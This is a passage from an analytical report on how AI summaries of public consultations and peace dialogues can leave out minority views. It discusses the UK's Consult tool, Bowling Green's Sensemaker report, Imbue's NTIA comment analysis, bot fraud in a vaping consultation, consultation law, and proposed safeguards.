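That result is less impressive than it sounds, because approval doesn't show what people want most. If 24 of the 120 participants cared more about ending the occupation than about anything in the letter, they might approve all five demands and still feel the letter misses their main point. The letter doesn't mention the occupation, although in the messages to residents, at least 84% of each side supported ending it. Balanced justified representation could detect this problem, but only with ratings of how well each statement expresses a person's view.

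A full audit would therefore need:

- ratings from participants, in their own languages, of the published statements and of some that the bridging step rejected
- a decision, before anyone sees the results, about whether people or sides count equally
- information on each person's side and subgroup, reported only for groups large enough to protect their members
- an auditor whom all sides trust with the unpublished results.

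Even this audit would miss people who were too afraid to take part. Organisers could try to reach some of them through trusted local groups, if those groups can do so safely.

### The case for common ground

There are good reasons to look for agreement in a conflict. The Alliance for Middle East Peace lobbies governments, and it could use a joint letter only if all sides would support it. Many people had doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible at all. A failed one could have deepened the division, and the early points of agreement helped to build trust. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2023), in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures*, studied CMI's dialogues in Yemen and Libya. They warn that more data about a conflict can lead to deadlock, whereas ambiguity can help people with different values keep talking. (All three have worked with CMI.)

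One objection to selecting common ground is that it leaves out dissent. People who disagree may seem to agree in the summary of their own dialogue. Julie Hawke of the peacebuilding organisation Build Up argues in an essay for the Kroc Institute that dialogue works when participants feel heard, which an accurate summary doesn't guarantee. Hawke wants facilitators to be able to use AI to find the main concerns while still identifying minority views. Berman (2023) goes further in *Women's Digital Inclusion in Peacemaking*, arguing that digital inclusion misrepresents women's agendas and denies women the chance to confront opponents of gender equality in person.

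Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour bland statements, and suggest measuring how concrete each statement is. In response to the concern about dissent, they say that participants could use the final vote to reject any statement that misrepresented them, and that the organisers withheld evidence of division because someone could have used it to disrupt peace efforts.

The first reply is only partly convincing, because a final vote can remove a bad statement but can't restore one that never reached the ballot. The second is stronger, but it only justifies keeping disagreements out of public documents, not hiding them from mediators. The organisers could publish the joint letter and give mediators a confidential summary of the disagreements, with the number of people on each side who hold each view. The summary would have to leave out details that could identify anyone,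 since a leak would be most dangerous for members of the smallest groups.

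## AI summaries in government and civic consultations

Public bodies have checked their AI tools more thoroughly than peacebuilders have, but most of the checks measure how well the software sorts replies into themes. They provide much less evidence about whose views the final report leaves out.

### The UK government's Consult

The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing them takes about 75,000 days of staff time, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do much of this work. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*, the tool first classifies each free-text answer by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then generates topics, merges similar ones, rewords them to remove any stance, and matches the answers to the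 final list.

An AI summary might record "Closing the stop is unfair to wheelchair users" as a disagreement under "Accessibility". The count would include the objection, but officials would have to read the answers to learn that people wanted a door-to-door service.

The published tests of Consult cover three consultations. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) covers a test on Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The UK government also evaluated Consult on a consultation about health and disability benefits. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports the results for a review of the water sector that informed the decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat.

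| Consultation | Responses | Consult compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 | F1 score of 0.76 | – |
| Benefits | 87,738 | F1 score of 0.816; reviewers left 73% of responses unchanged | Identical themes for 65% of responses |
| Water | Over 50,000 | 83% agreement | 55% agreement |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of Consult's labels that reviewers accepted) with recall (the share of the reviewers' labels that Consult found):

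F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, Consult missed about 18% of the correct labels in the benefits consultation and 24% in the Scottish one.

These are respectable results, given how often people disagree with each other. Lazar and Manuali similarly note that officials' own analysis probably loses information and introduces bias too. But the 73% figure comes from reviewers who could edit Consult's answers, and people may leave a plausible answer unchanged even if they would have chosen a different one. The comparison for the water review is fair only if the analysts hadn't seen Consult's answers first.

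### How a good score can hide a missing theme

Suppose 1,000 residents each raise one theme about the buses. A classifier labels 950 replies correctly, but it misses every request for ramps, which make up 2% of the total:

| Theme | True number | Number the classifier reports | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later buses | 700 | 750 | 0.97 |
| Cheaper fares | 280 | 250 | 0.94 |
| Ramps | 20 | 0 | 0 |

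The classifier labeled the 20 requests for ramps and 30 complaints about fares as comments about later buses. It is still 95% accurate, and the F1 score for all the labels together is also 0.95. Averaging the three themes' F1 scores gives 0.64, which at least suggests that something is wrong.

The order of the themes hasn't changed either. French and colleagues report that Consult ranked themes almost identically to expert reviewers, but this classifier would do the same. Consult's headline scores are overall figures, so they can't show whether it finds rare themes. To find out, an agency would need to calculate recall separately for each theme.

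Human checks can also miss rare views. In the water review, experts spent 22 hours checking the output. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds in the Scottish test. At that pace, experts could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of 50,000. If 20 of the 50,000 responses share a view, a random sample of 3,400 will miss all of them about a quarter of the time.

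Errors may also affect some people more than others. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool, and Computer Weekly reports that they warn in their evaluation that it may perform worse on slang or poor English. If immigrants raise a problem that nobody else has noticed, these mistakes could remove it from the results while hardly changing the average score.

### Bowling Green's town hall

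In Bowling Green, Kentucky, organisers used Polis to ask residents about the area's future. Government Technology reports that 7,890 people took part over 33 days and cast more than a million votes. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Google's Jigsaw team, counts 3,940 ideas. Jigsaw used its Sensemaker software to sort them and write a public report. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) says the report had 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

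A million votes is about 127 per person, so the average participant voted on only 3% of the ideas. Each idea got about 250 votes on average, which is plenty to estimate its popularity but, as with other sparse Polis votes, less useful for a proportionality audit.

The online report, which the design studio Polygraph helped build, counts the ideas under each subtopic, such as 330 for entertainment venues and activities. These counts don't show how many residents support the ideas, because one person can submit several ideas and many people can vote for the same one.

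Some of the AI-written topic summaries are also vague. The one on equity and inclusion lists "improving accessibility" among its themes, which could mean anything from ramps to translated forms. The "Other" category mentions "limited discussion of international relations and local taxation" without indicating whether people wanted higher or lower taxes. The ideas themselves are more informative, but a planner who reads only the summaries won't learn what these residents wanted.

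Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says the software saved 28 days of work on average and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. Neither figure measures accuracy, and both come from the company that supplies the software. Nobody appears to have published an independent assessment of the report. The PROSE researchers tested their own method on some of the Bowling Green data, but they didn't audit Jigsaw's summaries.

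### Imbue's abandoned summaries

The AI company Imbue analysed comments that individuals sent to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in 2023 about how to hold AI developers accountable. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* explains that the team first asked language models to summarise the comments, but abandoned this approach because the summaries "often hid important content" and didn't accurately reflect people's concerns. Imbue gives no examples or count of faulty summaries, so its account is useful but doesn't show how often the summaries failed.

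The team switched to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the author express concern about loss of privacy?" GPT-4 answered each question at least three times for each of 1,198 comments, and the team kept the most common answer. To check the results, the researchers answered the questions themselves for 18 comments and recruited 406 people to answer them for 929 comments.

GPT-4 matched the researchers' answers slightly more often than the recruits did, though the difference may be due to chance. Both were more likely to invent a concern than to miss one. Asking the models to reason before answering didn't help, partly because they sometimes cited evidence that wasn't in the comment. (The team used GPT-4 and Claude 2, so newer models may do better.)

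Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to check than summaries, but they only reveal concerns somebody thought to ask about. Imbue also rewrote or dropped questions its human raters couldn't agree on, which could exclude a subtle or unfamiliar concern. But it did ask the raters whether each comment raised anything else, and it recommends reading unusual comments directly.

A simple count can reverse a minority's position. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* found that 20 companies used the exact term "risk-based" to describe regulation, but only Imbue opposed that approach. Software that counted the phrase as support would have recorded Imbue as a supporter.

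### Why the respondents have to be real

Proportional representation assumes that each response comes from a different person. In October 2023, the UK government consulted the public about smoking and youth vaping and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged 90,835 (76%) fraudulent, leaving 27,921. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the episode in *Tobacco Control*, and the University of Bath announced their findings in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

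Almost all the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports Maani and Gilmore's calculation that 81.3% of respondents appeared to oppose the restrictions when the fake responses were included, but 79.6% were in favour once those responses were removed.

The fake responses would also have distorted a proportional slate. With five statements and all 118,756 responses counted, the quota a group must meet to be guaranteed representation is 23,751. Even 79.6% of the 27,921 valid respondents, about 22,200 people, would have fallen short of it, so a slate could have satisfied justified representation while leaving out four-fifths of the real respondents.

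The evidence of fraud is strong but not conclusive. The department said the responses didn't follow the order in which real people completed the form, and that many came at high speed from a few internet addresses. But it withheld the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore couldn't check its classification or find out who was responsible.

None of the flagged responses contained free text, so they would have distorted the count of multiple-choice answers but not a summary of written comments. A language model can easily write thousands of differently worded comments, which would be much harder to detect. Stricter identity checks might stop them but could also deter people who lack documents or are afraid to give their names.

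The government also set aside some responses that it had no reason to think were fake. SLR's *Views of convenience retailers ‘omitted’ from vaping and tobacco consultation* reports that the government removed 307 because the senders declared links to the tobacco industry. A Scottish grocers' association complained that this excluded shopkeepers who happened to sell tobacco. There may be good reasons to keep an industry from influencing health policy, but the government could have described the retailers' objections separately so that readers could judge them.

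### When removing duplicates helps or hurts a minority

Campaign letters are harder to deal with than fakes because a thousand identical letters may come from a thousand real people. In an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses were campaign responses. If every response counts, a group needs 133,687 people to be entitled to one of five statements in the summary, so the other 2,444 respondents are too few to be entitled to one. Excluding the campaign responses lowers that quota to 489.

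Neither approach is always fairer to minorities. Suppose 200 residents reply about the Mill Road bus stop, 40 of them wheelchair users who want to keep it, and the slate has five places:

| Method of counting | Total | Quota | Wheelchair users counted | Entitled to a statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each real person once | 200 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Everyone, plus 800 fake letters for closure | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | No |
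| Each distinct text once, if the 40 share a letter | 161 | 32.2 | 1 | No |

Removing the 800 fake letters restores the wheelchair users' claim. But if the wheelchair users all signed the same letter from a disability charity, removing repeated texts leaves only one of them in the count. Removing repeat submissions from the same person instead solves this problem.

In a Scottish consultation on vaping advertisements, five respondents sent more than one response, and the analysts kept only the latest from each, according to the Scottish Government's *Vaping products*. Checking the earlier versions for points missing from the last one would be safer still. When analysts can't tell who sent each response, they can publish the results with and without the repeated texts.

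Even a clean count represents only the people who chose to respond. Imbue's *The need for trust* found that 21% of the individuals who commented to the NTIA described themselves as artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce. A proportional summary would preserve that imbalance. Selecting participants at random can reduce it. PBS reports that a national project inspired by Bowling Green recruited about 2,500 Americans this way, covering every congressional district.

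### What the law requires

Consultation law protects points based on their relevance, not on how many people make them. US agencies, for example, must answer significant comments even if few people send them.

Courts in England and Wales apply four rules to public consultations, taken from a 1985 case against Brent council. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, explain them well enough for people to respond intelligently, and allow adequate time for responses. It must then conscientiously take those responses into account before deciding.

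A minister can follow the last rule without reading everything. In a 2005 case about herbal medicines, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' briefings, as long as they know enough to consider every legally relevant point. A summary that omits the retired engineer's warning about the weak bridge could therefore create a legal problem, even if it represents every large group accurately.

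Equality law also requires public authorities in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. If closing a bus stop would harm wheelchair users, the council has to consider that harm whether four or 400 of them reply.

None of these rules prohibits using AI to sort responses, but officials remain responsible for what the software misses. That responsibility will matter more if agencies also automate other steps. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) cites reports that the US Department of Transportation was planning to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. If a model also summarised the comments, an agency could adopt a rule after very little human reading.

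### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing claims to submissions | Exposes invented or distorted claims | One project matched nearly all its quotes to the source text |
| Participants' review of the draft | Lets people correct how the summary describes them | Critiques gave minority opinions more weight in small groups |
| A minority report | Makes room for groups below the quota | No comparative test found |
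| Published prompts | Lets outsiders find harmful instructions and repeat the analysis | No test of the effect on minorities found |
| Human reading of unusual replies | Finds views the software misses | Agencies do read replies, but their headline results don't show how many rare views this recovers |

Asking participants to review the draft summary has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from the Habermas Machine's groups of up to five people. In an open consultation, well-organised groups might send most of the corrections, and people who struggled to write their first response might not come back to check the draft.

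Tracing each sentence of a summary to its source submissions is good for catching errors in what the summary includes, but it doesn't show what the summary leaves out, such as a request for ramps. To find omissions, officials also need links from each submission to the part of the summary that covers it. They can then read the submissions that have no link.

A minority report suits small groups such as the 307 respondents with declared tobacco links or the 20 residents who want ramps. It should give each group's size and reasons, and the main summary should mention it so that readers don't overlook it. Someone still has to choose which groups to include, so it helps to publish the criteria in advance.

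Publishing a prompt would show, for example, whether the AI was told to list only the nine most common themes. Imbue published its prompt and code, and Jigsaw made its software open source. Outsiders also need the submissions to repeat an analysis, and these may be impossible to share if they contain private information.

People can read every response to a smaller consultation. NTIA says an employee read each of the more than 1,440 comments on AI accountability. At 23 seconds each, one person could check all 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green in about 25 hours. Where there is too much to read, Najera and colleagues propose having several models categorise the same comments and sending those on which they disagree to human reviewers. This uses reviewers' limited time well but misses any comment that every model misfiles in the same way, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the comments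 on which the models agree.

Organisers can test their safeguards by adding 20 invented replies expressing a rare view to a copy of the data and checking whether the view reaches the final report. The replies should be worded differently, since identical ones would be much easier to find.
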